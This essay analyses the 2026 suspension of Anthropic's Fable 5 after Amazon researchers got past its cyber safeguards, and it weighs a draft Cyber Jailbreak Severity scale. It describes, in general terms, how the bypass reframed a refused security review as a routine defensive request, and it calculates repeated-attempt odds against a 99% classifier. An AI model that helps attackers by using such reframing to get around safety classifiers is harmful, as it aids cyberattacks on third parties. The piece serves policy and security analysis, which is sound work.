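On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the government had asked for the tests. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, said only that governments often ask for its advice and that it keeps those discussions private.

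The two sides describe Friday differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that a fix or a pause would have avoided the order. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models.

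These accounts can be reconciled. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that officials had verbally described a possible jailbreak to the company, and Nolan cites a report that Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow. So Anthropic knew roughly what the complaint was and thought it too minor to justify a withdrawal.

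The order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. Even if Anthropic could have enforced the order exactly, it would have denied Fable to a British hospital but not to an American planning a cyberattack.

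The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper gives itself a month to repair a failed safeguard or restrict access, whereas the government wanted action within 90 minutes. Hacking risks can justify a faster response than biological ones, since an attacker may need only one good answer. But the haste is justified only if the attacker couldn't easily get that answer elsewhere.

The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. If so, this would be real misuse rather than just a test result. But Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

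### What the bypass gave an attacker

The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic sent her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when they made a routine defensive request. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers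 would use it.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, and all of them completed it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

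If those results are right, the reported output gave attackers no uplift. The result for Opus 4.8 is especially important because requests that Fable blocked would have been passed to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws.

But Anthropic is the only source for the comparison. Moussouris confirms what the Amazon researchers did and argues that every capable model can do this kind of work, but she doesn't report rerunning the tests. In its first statement, Anthropic also described the flaws as "previously known", which leaves out the planted ones that Moussouris mentions.

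The argument has a larger gap. It shows that these flaws were easy to find, but not that the same technique would have failed on harder ones. Suppose Fable can find 100 flaws in some software and Opus 4.8 can find 60 of them. If a jailbreak unlocked all 100 and someone sampled five at random, there would be only about a 7% chance that Opus 4.8 could find all five. If Opus 4.8 did find all five, that would be good evidence that the jailbreak unlocked only the easy flaws. But the Amazon researchers chose flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models might well find those even if the technique also worked on harder ones.

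Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Trying it on flaws that only Mythos can find would settle whether that is true, but Anthropic's announcement describes no such test.

The government seems to have been more worried about the model's capabilities than about the outputs already obtained by bypassing its safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none was more capable than Mythos. On this view, a simple bypass of a very capable model is alarming even if it first yields something harmless, because a company that missed it may have missed a worse one. Anthropic's answer is that its safeguards have a wide margin whose outer edge should fail first, so a bypass there reveals little about the core. Neither side published the evidence that would show which is right.

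SC Media reports that more than 100 security specialists, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Luta Security, the signatories Moussouris knew of hadn't read the Amazon report. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued Fable, but it doesn't show how serious the bypass was.

### A classifier for one technique

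Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also says the government's testing centre, CAISI, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but that claim isn't in Anthropic's announcement.

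Blocking 99% of attempts may not stop even someone who only copies the technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt would leave a record, though, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

The 99% figure doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing the request until it works. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, which is more relevant to that kind of attacker, though FAR.AI didn't adapt its tests to refusals either.

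Some bypass will probably always exist. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. That is a good reason to distrust any company that calls its model jailbreak-proof. But the proof applies equally to a safeguard that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes a year, and in Clymer and colleagues' formula a safeguard reduces risk by slowing attackers down.

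Anthropic's argument implies that the new classifier removed almost no risk. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws. The classifier reduces risk only if Anthropic was wrong and the technique could also have found harder flaws. Otherwise it was close to security theater, though perhaps of the kind Schneier defends. It calmed a fear that Anthropic thought exaggerated and returned a useful product to its users.

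Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests, so the usual result for users was a weaker answer and some irritation. Even asking for reading material on the subject could trigger a block. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its author was switched to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks.

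Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but she was right about the effect on defenders. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said the new model would let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was much the same kind of help that had led to the shutdown less than three months earlier. It also said that Fable 5.1 mistakenly blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch.

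### The draft severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

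A jailbreak gets a score on four axes. The table's last column is an inference from the five attacker types, not part of Anthropic's draft.

| Axis | Scores high if | Scores low if | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even experts | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | Skilled specialists and state-backed teams |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw | Novices and organised groups that need help at several steps |
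| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | Novices, and specialists who know little about AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Casual users and novices, who rely on what others publish |

State-backed teams have staff who can find and refine their own jailbreaks, so the last two axes hardly matter for them, but those axes may determine whether a novice's attack happens at all. On capability gain, the top score is for output that is of expert quality or speeds up experts, so a jailbreak that helps only beginners scores lower, even though there are many more beginners.

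The sum of the four scores determines the level, except that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is always CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a demonstration of a common attack on website databases, the sort found in any tutorial, is CJS-0.

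On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon bypass would also be rated CJS-0. The rating would ignore how easy the bypass was, although that ease was much of what made the story alarming. Ignoring ease is reasonable if the bypass really adds no capability, but the rating then depends entirely on whether that judgment is right.

### What Log4Shell shows about the baseline

The Log4Shell jailbreak from the first section would have been rated severe on the draft scale in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak with the same answer would be rated CJS-0 today. Ratings should therefore include a date, because an old rating may be badly wrong.

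In that example the score falls along with the danger, because defenders now know about the flaw and can repair it. But the score can also fall while the danger grows. Suppose only Fable can find a certain class of flaws, and a jailbreak that unlocks this ability scores high. A month later another company releases a model that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks. The score falls because jailbreaking Fable no longer adds any capability, yet attackers are better off than before. The lower score would be correct about Fable, since fixing its jailbreak would no longer help much, but a government that watched only the ratings would miss the increased threat.

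### Problems with adding up the scores

Adding four numbers can hide an extreme one. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and that there are two jailbreaks. One is secret and difficult, and it helps experts attack power grids in a way they couldn't before. The other is a public prompt that makes beginners slightly better at a range of simple attacks.

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
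|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret power-grid jailbreak | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Public prompt for beginners | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The beginners' prompt scores twice as high, which may be correct. If each point stands for a doubling of risk, adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying factors, much as the sum in the first section does, and the prompt would be 64 times as risky. But this works only if a point of discoverability adds as much risk as a point of capability gain, and nobody has measured whether it does. The total also doesn't show which attackers benefit. Publishing the four scores beside the level would fix that with no downside.

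Anthropic's draft partly deals with the problem by treating the total as a minimum, so a developer can raise the level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others. Under this rule, the power-grid jailbreak could still be rated critical.

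However, the developer decides whether to raise the level, and it also sets the four scores, including the capability score that can end the process at zero. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other companies to adopt it, for other kinds of misuse as well as hacking. But their worry about developers grading leniently applies here too, because the company that drafted the scale had just been through a dispute in which the scale would have supported its position.

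Resilient Cyber draws a different lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used those ratings to decide what to repair first, although CVSS base scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them. Anthropic's four axes have similar gaps. They don't cover whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, though the company says active use in a devastating attack would trigger an immediate response. They also don't distinguish a jailbroken customer-service chatbot from a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers.

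The article proposes handing the scale to an independent body, preferably a scoring project run by the security organisation OWASP. Its author is a founding member of that project, but the case for an outside owner doesn't depend on choosing OWASP.

The scale does not yet appear to have become a standard. Anthropic published it as an early draft and asked for criticism. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed scale overlaps with much of it and might be easier for rival companies to accept. Anthropic has begun to use similar language, writing in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. If "critical" there means CJS-4, the statement would be true even if testers had found jailbreaks rated high.
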